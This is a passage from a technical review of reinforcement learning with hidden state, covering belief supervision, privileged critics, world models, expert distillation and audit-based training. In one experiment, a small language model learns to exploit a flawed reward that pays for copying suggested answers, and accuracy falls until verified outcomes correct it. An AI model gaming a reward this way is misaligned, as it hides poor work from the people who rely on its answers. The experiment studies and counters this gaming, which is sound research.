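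Each belief update is a separate training example with its own correct answer, so the training signal doesn't have to travel back through the episode, as it does in a recurrent network trained on reward. The policy takes the belief's parameters as input, and the reward signal doesn't change the belief network.

Avalos and colleagues prove that the value of a history in the learned model differs from its true value by at most L/(1 − γ) on average, where L combines the errors in the model and in the belief updates. The average is over the histories that the current policy produces, so the guarantee doesn't require small errors on every history, but it also doesn't cover histories that the policy rarely reaches. They also prove that histories with similar learned beliefs have similar optimal values, although this bound becomes loose for rare histories.

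The experiments compared WBU with a recurrent agent trained on reward and with DVRL, an earlier method that learns beliefs from observations. In a card game where the agent must name the suit it saw eight steps earlier, only WBU showed that it could remember it. WBU also earned the most reward in a version of Space Invaders that hid which way the aliens were moving. When the agent had to balance a pole without seeing velocities, the recurrent agent learned faster and WBU caught up later.

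Neither competitor saw the hidden states, so these results don't separate the benefit of labels from the benefit of learning the update rule. The card game also doesn't show that labels are necessary for memory, because a transformer that Kwon and colleagues trained without labels made accurate predictions in a similar game with delays of up to 64 steps.

### Showing the state to the critic

Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values so that training can judge the actor's choices. A common measure of how good an action was is

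δ = r + γV̂(next) − V̂(now)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic expected, and training makes it more likely. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave the critic the full state of a physics simulator while the actor saw only camera images. The agent had to move a particle, a two-joint arm or a block to a goal, and earned a reward only for getting close enough. Giving the critic the full state improved performance significantly, and making one of the actor's layers predict that state sped up training further. Pinto and colleagues also randomised textures, lighting and camera positions in the simulator, and the resulting policies picked up, pushed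 and moved a block with a real robot arm without training on any real data.

Many later successes have used critics with privileged information. Lambrechts and colleagues list the magnetic control of plasma in a fusion reactor, champion-level drone racing, and a robot that beat elite table tennis players.

However, Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that a critic that sees only the state can mislead the actor. When the agent needs memory, its future reward depends on what it knows, which the state doesn't reveal. Baisero and Amato point out that the images in Pinto and colleagues' tasks show almost the entire workspace, so those tasks hardly test partial observability.

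Sphinx makes the problem easy to see. Suppose that the answer leaves no trace in the hidden state. The state is then the same before and after the question, so the critic assigns both moments the same value, whatever that value is. Ignoring discounting, these values cancel, and asking gives

δ = −0.2 + V̂(s) − V̂(s) = −0.2

Asking therefore appears only to reduce reward, even for an agent that would use the answer perfectly. The correct calculation for such an agent is −0.2 + 1 − 1/3 = 0.47, because the answer raises its chance of opening the right box from one third to certainty. In the actual game, the number stays on the screen for one step, so the critic can credit the question, but it then penalizes the next action, when the number disappears. In practice, methods often combine rewards from several steps, which reduces this error but may not remove it.

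Baisero and Amato also show that the value of a state is generally not well defined when the policy depends on the history. Computing it would require the probability of every possible history, of any length, given the state, and that probability depends on how much of the episode has passed. A critic can still train on such data, but its target value keeps shifting.

Their remedy is to give the critic both the history h and the state s. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, its values are correct:

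E[V(h, s) | h] = V(h)

Suppose an agent hasn't asked and is about to open box 1. The critic receives the hidden state, so it predicts 1 when box 1 is the right box, which happens a third of the time, and 0 otherwise. These predictions average 1/3, the correct value for an agent without that information. On tasks with significant partial observability, the unbiased method learned better policies than ordinary actor-critic and the state-only critic, or learned faster. In one of these tasks, the agent has to find a beacon and remember its colour, which shows which of two exits is good.

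The history-state critic can also give earlier feedback. When the agent turns towards box 2 after hearing "box 2", the critic's value estimate can rise at once, because its input includes which box is right. But this doesn't remove the trap, because the correct value of δ for asking is still −0.2 while the agent ignores the answers. That fits the Sphinx results, where the unbiased method made some progress at a penalty of 0.2 but didn't learn to ask at 0.3.

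### Critics with only part of the state

The critic doesn't need the full state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that it can use any signal i that depends on the current state, together with the history, without biasing the policy gradient. The reason is that

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a)

The actor chooses its action from h alone, so the signal's effects average out. The signal could even be the action that an expert that sees the full state would take. The critic could then benefit from the expert's knowledge without the actor having to copy the expert.

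Ebi and colleagues tested this on twelve tasks, with 20 runs each, against ordinary actor-critic and critics that received the full state. Partial signals often matched or beat the full state. In Concentration, a card-matching game, the full-state version had trouble converging, probably because the state contained many irrelevant features. In Repeat First, where the agent must remember the first card, ordinary actor-critic did best. For the six POPGym tasks, which include both of these games, they show only the best of their signals, which favours their method.

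A good signal gives the critic information about future reward that isn't already in the history. Ebi and colleagues propose testing for this before training. They predict both the return and the signal from the history and action, then check whether the prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the critic's summary of the history lacks.

### Predicting the state inside a world model

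A world model like Dreamer normally learns by reconstructing observations. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst introduced a variant, Informed Dreamer, in *Informed POMDP* (2023). It reconstructs privileged information i instead, which may be the full state or something between the state and the observation. With m for the memory and e for the latent, and leaving out the reward, the objective becomes

Σₜ E_q[ log p(iₜ | mₜ, eₜ) − KL( q(eₜ | mₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(eₜ | mₜ) ) ]

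Informed Dreamer changes only Dreamer's reconstruction target, from oₜ to iₜ. The encoder q still receives only the observation, so the agent can use the encoder after training. Informed Dreamer often learned faster and found better policies than Dreamer, but it did worse in some environments.

Lambrechts and colleagues trace part of the problem to a mismatch in this objective. The encoder has to produce a latent that explains i without seeing i. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the information gap, which adds to the conditioning gap that Dreamer already has. If the observation reveals nothing about i, the latent can't help to reconstruct i, and the decoder learns to output the mean.

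They conclude that Informed Dreamer doesn't benefit when i contains more information about the state than the observation does, and suggest that its gains may come from i containing less irrelevant detail. That conclusion seems too strong for facts that the agent has already observed. After the sphinx answers, the history determines the right box, so the memory can predict it even when the current screen doesn't show it. If i marks the right box, forgetting the answer raises the loss at every step of the walk, not just when the agent opens a box. The information gap affects facts that the history leaves uncertain, but labels can still improve the memory of facts that the history determines.

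To narrow the gap, Lambrechts and colleagues add a second encoder that receives i during training. In the resulting method, Reinformed Dreamer, the decoder reconstructs i from this privileged encoder's latents. The training loss pulls the prior's predictions and each encoder's latents towards each other, so the ordinary encoder learns from the privileged one indirectly. The ordinary encoder also has its own reconstruction loss. After training, the agent uses only the ordinary encoder, as before.

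They tested Reinformed Dreamer on versions of Mountain Hike, on POPGym, and on simulated robots that observed only the velocities of their joints. With five runs per task, it matched or beat both Dreamer and Informed Dreamer in all but four environments. It also matched or beat Scaffolder, which trains a separate privileged world model, in all but four. Better use of the labels thus made the gains more consistent. Reinformed Dreamer took about 20% longer to train than Dreamer, while Scaffolder took roughly 80% to 120% longer.

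### Copying an expert that sees everything

The designer can also train an expert that acts on the hidden state and then teach the agent to copy the expert. Learning to act is easier when the state is visible, and copying gives the agent a correct action to imitate at every step instead of a late reward. This approach, called expert distillation, has worked well for walking robots and self-driving cars.

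Song and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated locomotion tasks: a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. The expert saw the full state. The agent usually saw only the last three camera images, which let it estimate speeds but gave it only a short memory. They tested two distillation methods. In behaviour cloning, the agent learned to copy recordings of the expert. In DAgger, the agent acted for itself and the expert supplied the right action for the situations the agent reached.

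With deterministic movement, DAgger reached the best final performance on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning, even including the time to train the expert. Behaviour cloning did well on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to the robots' actions. Reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as the noise increased. It also sometimes improved when the agent could see more images, while DAgger did not.

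Their theory helps explain this reversal. Suppose an observation reveals the state with probability 1 − δ and may otherwise be misleading. If the dynamics are deterministic and δ is small, the agent soon works out the state and can keep track of it through later bad observations. The expected loss from imperfect copying then stays proportional to δ, however long the episode is. If the dynamics are random, the agent can lose track of the state again at each bad observation. In the worst case, the difference between the agent's behaviour and the expert's grows in proportion to δH, where H is the number of steps. With δ = 0.01 and H = 500, the agent can expect about five bad observations. If the environment picks a new random state at every step, earlier observations don't help the agent work out the state at any of those points.

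Neither distillation nor reinforcement learning can identify the hidden state when the observations don't reveal it. But reinforcement learning can learn which action is best given that uncertainty, while distillation learns to imitate an expert that sees the hidden state and so isn't uncertain.

One remedy is to choose a different expert. In an environment with noise of standard deviation 0.2, Song and colleagues tried experts trained with noise between 0.1 and 0.5. Copying some of the experts trained with more noise than 0.2 worked better than copying the one trained at 0.2. The benefit was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and there was none when the movement was deterministic. Extra noise probably helps because it makes the expert act similarly in similar states, so the agent loses less when it can't tell those states apart.

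### What the expert never shows

Distillation has a more basic flaw when the agent must gather information. An expert that sees the full state never needs to look, listen or ask, so it never demonstrates these actions to the agent.

In the tiger problem, the expert always opens the door with the prize. Suppose the agent copies it as closely as possible, choosing each door with the probability it assigns to the prize being there. At the start, its belief is 50:50, so it opens either door at random and expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If it instead listened until it had heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, it would choose correctly 97% of the time after an average of about 2.7 listens, for an expected return of about +4 for the round. In Sphinx, the expert walks straight to the correct box, and an agent that copies it can only guess, earning 0.33 on average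 instead of 0.8.

More demonstrations don't help. DAgger doesn't help either, because the expert still recommends the right door or box in every situation, even when the agent has no way of knowing which one is right.

Song and colleagues cite earlier work on this failure and leave tasks that require active information-gathering to future research. Their locomotion results therefore don't show how well distillation would work on such tasks. Lambrechts and colleagues describe a method by Warrington and colleagues that addresses the failure by constraining the expert so that imitating it leads to an optimal policy for the agent. Using the state as a prediction target or giving it to an unbiased critic also avoids the failure, because the policy still learns from reward and can learn that gathering information increases it.

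### Better beliefs, faster credit or better exploration?

Hidden-state labels could improve the agent's beliefs, show it sooner which actions were good, or lead it to more useful experience. Most comparisons can't separate these effects. In MiniPacman, the state-supervised agent had both better beliefs and higher rewards, but that doesn't show how much of the increase in reward came from the better beliefs.

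Some results don't depend on better memory. Pinto and colleagues trained policies that acted on a single image showing nearly everything, so a belief could add little. They attribute the improvement to the critic, which learned values much faster from the state. In the deterministic locomotion tasks, the distilled agent and the reinforcement learning agent could use the same three images, but the distilled agent had the advantage of learning from an expert that had already explored and solved the credit assignment problem.

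Asymmetric critics also leave the actor's inputs unchanged, so Ebi and colleagues attribute the gains to better value estimates. Better value estimates can still improve the actor's memory indirectly, through the policy and the data it collects. In a theoretical analysis summarised by Lambrechts and colleagues, these methods have an advantage when the agent's memory represents different situations in the same way. The memory is fixed in that analysis, so the advantage doesn't come from learning a better one.

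In one experiment, Ebi and colleagues also tested whether any additional variation in the critic's input would help, perhaps by making the agent explore more. They built an artificial environment in which five features describe each state. The agent sees the first two, and the reward depends almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. They varied which other features the critic could see, ran each version ten times, and measured the total reward during training.

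| Extra features visible to the critic | Total reward during training |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary actor-critic) | 106,000 |
| third | 108,000 |
| fourth | 108,000 |
| fifth | 110,000 |
| fourth and fifth | 123,000 |
| third, fourth and fifth (full state) | 119,000 |

Adding the irrelevant third feature made almost no difference, while adding both relevant features helped. This counts against the idea that extra variation alone is enough, although Baisero proposed a slightly different control, which replaces the state with random noise. The standard deviation across runs was between 16,000 and 20,000, so the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

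The extra features may not have given the critic any new information. The environment has only 20 states, and the agent sees the first two features without noise. If each state has its own fixed features, those two features already identify the state. The fourth and fifth features would then help only because they make the reward easier to predict, which was another of Baisero's possible explanations.

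The strongest case for better beliefs comes from Believer. In Sphinx, predicting the raw state used the same kind of labelled random data as the full method. The full method's success depended on predicting the relevant part of the state instead, so labels and varied experience were not enough on their own. Any effect of the labels on exploration is indirect, since Believer gets no bonus for asking and only learns to use the answers sooner.

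Even these results don't isolate the effect of the hidden-state labels. Believer trains its beliefs separately from its policy, while recurrent PPO trains its memory through the policy's reward. Kwon and colleagues found that a similar separation helped on memory tasks even without hidden-state labels. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version of Believer that kept the same three phases but used a target built only from observations and rewards. Some of Believer's lead in Sphinx may therefore come from training in separate phases rather than from seeing the hidden state.

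## When nobody can supply the hidden state

Hidden-state labels usually come from simulators, which contain only the variables and rules that someone has written into them. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* shows this clearly because its labels are each a sentence with a known source.

### Where the labels come from

The method, STRAT, trains an agent to describe its situation in XLand-MiniGrid, a generator of small grid-world tasks. The agent sees its heading and a 5-by-5 patch of a 9-by-9 grid. Each task has a goal, such as standing near a purple square, and rules that turn objects into other objects when they come into contact. The agent is not told the goal or the rules. It earns a reward only if it achieves the goal within 243 steps, and the reward is higher if it finishes sooner.

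The agent is a transformer trained with PPO. STRAT adds an auxiliary loss for predicting a description with five lines:

| Line | Content | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Position | coordinates and heading | the simulator's state |
| Goal | for example, "near purple square" | the task's definition |
| Subgoal | the next step towards the goal | a plan computed from the task's rules |
| Action | the last action, and whether it brought the agent closer | the agent's own action and its critic's value estimates |
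| Inventory | the object the agent is carrying | the simulator's state |

A program fills in the subgoal line by working backwards from the goal. It finds the rule that produces the required object, then the rules that produce its ingredients, until it reaches objects already on the grid. An agent without a simulator couldn't do this, because it would need the rules it is trying to discover. It could fill in the action line by itself and could often estimate its position by adding up its moves.

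A comparison of STRAT with plain PPO covered 60 tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods solved the easy tasks, in which the goal object is already on the grid. In the medium tasks, the agent has to create that object before reaching it or picking it up, and STRAT did better on all 15. In the hard tasks, the agent also has to place the object beside another. STRAT did better on 40% of these, and neither method solved the rest. Neither solved any of the hardest tasks, in which an earlier step requires lining up two objects.

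In tests on two medium tasks, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, while agents that predicted only their position and last action did well. Removing the position line hurt performance, but removing the action line didn't. The labels that required the most knowledge of the task were therefore the least useful on their own. This is encouraging for agents without a simulator, because position is much easier to measure than a plan is to compute. However, the study didn't compare STRAT with a label-free auxiliary loss such as self-prediction, so it shows that labels can beat reward alone but doesn't establish that they were necessary.

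### Four situations

The available labels depend on where the agent will work. One example is a kitchen robot that has to weigh several parcels to find the odd one out.

If the robot will work only in a simulator, or the task is a card game or a program that the designer can run exactly, the labels are exact and take almost no effort to get. The designer may also be able to compute the belief itself. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on vision-language models, which take in images and text. In one task, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two without finding it. If the agent now names a cup, it has a 50% chance of being right, and a reward based on the true state would reinforce a lucky guess. The paper's method, RLVB, instead computes the exact belief and rewards each action according to how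 likely a teacher acting on that belief would be to choose it. Guessing gets a reward of −7.42 whether or not the guess is right, and lifting another cup gets about 0.

In the second situation, the simulator differs from the world where the robot will work. The robot can still learn which actions are informative, but the probabilities in its beliefs may be wrong. Suppose an agent trains on Lying Sphinx, where the sphinx answers at random half the time, and then meets a sphinx that does so 80% of the time. After two answers that name the same box, the agent will believe that box is right with probability 8/9, or about 89%, when the correct probability is about 60%.

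Sin and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training agents on small games and then moving them to RoboQuest, a set of ten robot manipulation tasks in simulated kitchens that includes the parcel task. No exact belief is available there. RLVB raised the success rate of one model with 4 billion parameters from 34% to 61%. Across three models, the trained agents gathered all the required evidence before answering in 74% of episodes, compared with 36% for the original models. The agents mainly carried over the habit of collecting enough evidence. RoboQuest is a simulation, so the result doesn't show how well this habit would transfer to a real robot.

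Sometimes the designer has no simulator but can take extra measurements. A laboratory can put scales under the shelves during training, and a hospital may learn the correct diagnosis weeks after a patient's first visit. The agent can then learn about the real world directly, but only about the variables that someone measured. If staff weigh only parcels that look suspicious, the labels will misrepresent ordinary parcels, a problem that measuring a random sample avoids.

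In the last situation, there is no agreed list of state variables. The robot may have to judge whether the person who left a parcel on the table wanted it opened. No sensor records intentions, and two people who know all the facts may still describe the intention differently. But the robot can learn how people behave, such as whether they will object or what they will answer if it asks.

### Checking a belief without labels

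Labels are also needed to check a belief. Without them, researchers can score only forecasts of observable events.

Forecasts reveal many errors. In Lying Sphinx, two answers to the same question agree 50% of the time, but only 36% of the time with the less reliable sphinx. The agent can therefore discover that its model is wrong by counting how often answers match, even if it never finds out which box was right.

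But no such count can reveal an error about aliased states, such as those in the float environment and its variant, so even perfect forecasts don't prove that an agent's beliefs about hidden states are correct.

STRAT's developers used labels from the simulator to probe what their agents had learned. Outside a simulator, this kind of test is possible only where someone can measure the hidden variable.

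### Asking questions about the future

A designer who can't list the hidden states can list questions instead. *Descriptive History Representations* (Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a summary of a history as good enough if it supports the same answers to all relevant questions as the full history does. The answers make up the belief state if every question has the form "How likely is state s?", and a PSR if the questions are about tests. But a designer can also ask which of two films a person would prefer, without deciding what hidden variables make up that person's taste.

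Training uses recorded sequences of behaviour, each split into a past and a future. A program generates questions that can be answered from the future part. A language model reads ten past interactions and writes a profile of the user, at most 256 tokens long. The same model answers the questions from the profile alone, using a different prompt, and recommends an item using a third. Training rewards profiles that lead to good recommendations and to answers that resemble the true ones.

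Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on film ratings from MovieLens and product reviews from Amazon. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted which of two items a user would prefer.

| Model | Amazon, before | Amazon, after | MovieLens, before | MovieLens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma V3 4B | 34% | 71% | 37% | 74% |
| Gemma V3 12B | 67% | 75% | 58% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69% | 74% | 62% | 82% |

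Guessing would be right about half the time, so part of the smallest model's gain probably comes from learning to answer in the required format. The larger models' gains are harder to explain this way. Recommendations also improved. Gemini's average reward on MovieLens rose from 0.68 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method assumes that someone can choose the right questions and that the answers can be found in later behaviour. In these experiments, the questions were so close to the task that they served much the same purpose as task-specific labels, since an agent that can compare two films can nearly recommend one. The model also learned from recorded behaviour and never had to decide whether to ask a user for more information.

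Aliasing remains a problem too. Two people may buy the same children's shoes, one for their own child and one as a gift. Nothing in their behaviour distinguishes them until their later purchases differ.

### Paying to check hidden events

In other settings, the agent can uncover hidden facts by spending resources. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an inspection robot that can request a sensor reading before it opens a door. Wang distinguishes between an audit, which reveals a hidden event within an episode, and a verification, which reveals whether the final outcome was good. Wang's method, DORL, obtains both for random samples of training episodes. It trains the agent's memory to predict the audit results and trains the policy on the verified outcomes. The trained policy does not need audits.

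Audits are useful when several hidden events jointly determine the right action. Suppose each event is +1 or −1, and the right action depends on the product of all k events. An early cue predicts each event imperfectly. Let μ be the correlation between a cue and its event, so that μ = 0.8 means they match 90% of the time. A single cue reveals nothing about the right action, because the other events could reverse it. The outcome correlates only with the product of all the cues, and only with strength μᵏ, whereas each audit correlates with its own cue with strength μ. The number of episodes needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square:

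- learning from outcomes: on the order of 1/μ²ᵏ
- learning from audits: on the order of 1/μ²

With μ = 0.6 and k = 4, these are about 60 and 2.8. Wang ran this case with 32 possible cues, using simple learners that already knew the form of the problem. The learner that saw only outcomes needed a median of 21,176 episodes, and the one with audits needed 598. Counting each audit as a tenth of a verification, learning from outcomes took the equivalent of 87 times as many verifications.

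Wang then trained recurrent agents with PPO in a corridor where the cues appear early and the agent acts at the end. With two or three hidden events, agents trained on outcomes alone did no better than an agent without memory, even when Wang verified every episode, which took about five to six times the resources DORL used. DORL's typical success rate was within 0.07 of the best possible.

Adding a loss for predicting the next observation made no difference. The cues are independent random signals, so remembering them doesn't help predict later screens. This is a clear example of audits being able to train a memory when observation prediction can't, though Wang designed the task that way.

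In a harder version, the agent also had to walk around a grid to find the cues. DORL solved five of ten worlds in each of two tasks. The same method without training audits solved two in the first task and six in the second. The differences were not statistically significant, so the benefit of audits is much less certain when exploration is also difficult.

Audits can't replace verified outcomes either. Two worlds can have identical observations and audit results even if every action that succeeds in one fails in the other. An agent that never verifies an outcome receives the same data in both, so it has no basis for learning a different policy for each. Any policy's success rates in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in one of them it succeeds no more than half the time.

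Fortunately, a few verified outcomes can be enough. If Y is the true outcome, g is a cheap estimate of it, and the agent verifies a random proportion ρ of episodes, DORL uses the reward

R = g + (V/ρ)(Y − g)

where V is 1 for a verified episode and 0 otherwise. Since V/ρ averages 1, R averages Y however poor the estimate g is. In a separate arithmetic experiment, Wang trained a small language model on a cheap reward that also paid for copying a suggested answer. Its accuracy fell to 32%, close to the 30% of suggestions that were correct. Using this correction and verifying only 5% of the answers kept final accuracy between 96% and 98%.

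Verified outcomes can also be used to evaluate a finished agent. Wang used 2,000 verified episodes to calculate a lower limit on each agent's performance, and the limit was correct in 551 of 560 runs. This kind of test measures how well an agent acts but not whether its beliefs are right.

The approach assumes that the designer knows which hidden events are worth checking and has a reliable way to check them. It therefore suits the robot with scales under its shelves much better than the one that has to infer someone's intentions. All the test worlds were synthetic or partly synthetic.

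### Letting a language model propose the hidden states

A language model already contains a great deal of general knowledge about how environments work. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, use this knowledge to fill the gaps that observations leave. Their method, Pinductor, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and ten demonstrations without hidden states. It writes a program for the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards.
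2. A particle filter runs the program on the demonstrations and checks how well its simulated observations match the real ones.
3. The language model sees the score and the worst mismatches, and revises the program. This repeats for several rounds.
4. A planner uses the best program to update beliefs and choose actions.

Six and colleagues compared Pinductor with POMDP Coder, a similar method that is given the true states after each episode. The two performed about equally well on five MiniGrid tasks and on an easy version of Minesweeper, where both won 67% of games. Pinductor's beliefs also put more probability on the true state as an episode went on. For Pinductor, the true states were used only to measure this. With the demonstrations and three episodes of its own experience, it was competitive with deep reinforcement learning methods that had 1,000 episodes.

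Revising the program was essential. On a task with lava, the program from a single request to the language model succeeded in only 8% of episodes, compared with 83% for the full method.

The limits of this approach showed in Block, a game in which a gripper moves stacked blocks and the agent sees only the stack at its current column. POMDP Coder won every game, while Pinductor won 60%. Part of the difference in reward came from the extra steps the agent needed to work out the state. Six and colleagues trace the rest to one rule about what happens when the gripper reaches the end of the row. The demonstrations weren't enough to determine this rule, and the agent's own experience didn't reliably correct a wrong guess.

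Pinductor's score has a weakness that could hide other errors. It is

Σₜ E[log O(oₜ₊₁ | s, aₜ)]

where the average is over the belief after the agent has seen oₜ₊₁. This is the reconstruction term of the ELBO without the KL term, so it measures whether some plausible state explains an observation, not whether the model expected it. In Sphinx, suppose a false model moved the prize to a random box before every answer. Once an answer arrived, the model's belief would shift to the named box, which explains the answer perfectly. The false model would therefore score as well as the true one. A score based on forecasts would expose it as soon as the agent asked twice, because it gives the repeated answer a probability of only one third. The language model's expectation that prizes stay put presumably makes such programs rare.

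Pinductor needs no hidden-state labels, but it is still given a list of hidden variables, such as the agent's position and the object it carries, and a hand-written measure of how similar two observations are. It therefore helps little when nobody agrees on the variables. Six and colleagues also report poor early results on a task with continuous observations.

### Agents that write down their beliefs

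Language models can also act as agents themselves and keep their beliefs as text. They then don't have to reread a growing history, and people can read their stated beliefs. In *ABBEL* (2025), the model rewrites its belief after each observation and acts on it instead of the history. In Wordle, where a player guesses a secret word from feedback on each letter, this belief can replace the list of past guesses. *Beyond Memory* (2026) adds a component that checks whether each update is consistent and supported by the evidence. This check needs no hidden-state labels, but a belief can pass it and still be wrong about anything the evidence doesn't settle.

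Other methods again use the simulator's true state during training. *LAMB* (2026) stores several weighted hypotheses as vectors instead of text and learns partly from state labels. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write beliefs and another to act on them in text adventure games. Each belief is a list of claims with certainty words ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". A separate language model checks the claims against the game's true state and checks whether each update takes in the new observation. Both results form part of the belief model's reward.

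With a 4-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE succeeded in 79.3% of episodes, averaged over three kinds of game. Removing the judged rewards lowered the average to 75.3%. Success fell from 88% to 72% in the quests used for training, but rose from 69% to 82% in a cooking game the model hadn't trained on. The judged rewards may therefore have improved performance on familiar tasks but made generalisation somewhat worse. Using only "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the average to 65.3%, so the finer levels of uncertainty were useful.

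It is less clear whether these beliefs are well calibrated. Singh and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). It fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, which they describe as well calibrated. But giving every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25, which is better. The score is high partly because they count "unknown" as a probability near 0, although the judge found that 68% of such claims early in an episode were true. If "unknown" meant 50%, those claims would score 0.25 instead of about 0.68. The words "confirmed" and "almost certain" were much more reliable, since at least 91% of the claims they described were true.

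An accurate written belief helps only if the agent acts on it. Before RLVB training, the models that Sin and colleagues tested often listed several possible answers and then immediately chose one. They did this on 3–68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, depending on the model and the task. After training, the figure was 0.1–2.2%. Training did not consistently make the written beliefs more accurate. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for accurate beliefs, its success rate didn't improve on the training games and fell on the other two sets of tasks. For these agents, the exact belief was more useful for guiding when to act than as a target for their written beliefs.

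### Will better simulators and pretraining make labels unnecessary?

The shortage of labels may well matter less over time. As simulators improve, more tasks fall into the first of the four situations. For agents that use software, the designer can often run the real program and inspect its files and memory. The RoboQuest results also suggest that an agent may not need labels for each new task, because training on a few games with exact beliefs may be enough to teach it when to keep looking.

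Large-scale pretraining strengthens this case. Pinductor nearly matched a method given access to the true states on most tasks, and it performed better with more capable language models. Most of the other agents described here use models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models of 2026, so their tendency to guess too early may not carry over to larger models.

A learned simulator doesn't necessarily supply labels for the hidden state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what an agent will observe next in seven domains, including Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. Such a model could provide large amounts of practice, but its training target is the next observation, which doesn't distinguish between hidden states that produce the same observations.

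Pretraining is not purely unsupervised in the sense used here, because its text includes repair reports, medical case histories and game guides in which people recorded hidden facts after discovering them. A model trained on such text has in effect learned from other people's labels. This should help most when a new environment resembles those that people have written about.

It helps less with facts specific to one environment, such as what a particular gripper does at the end of its row. When Six and colleagues sent a language model the same Block request 50 times, it returned an exactly correct program 36% of the time. A stronger model might guess correctly more often, but someone would still have to move the gripper to the end of the row to check whether a particular guess is right.
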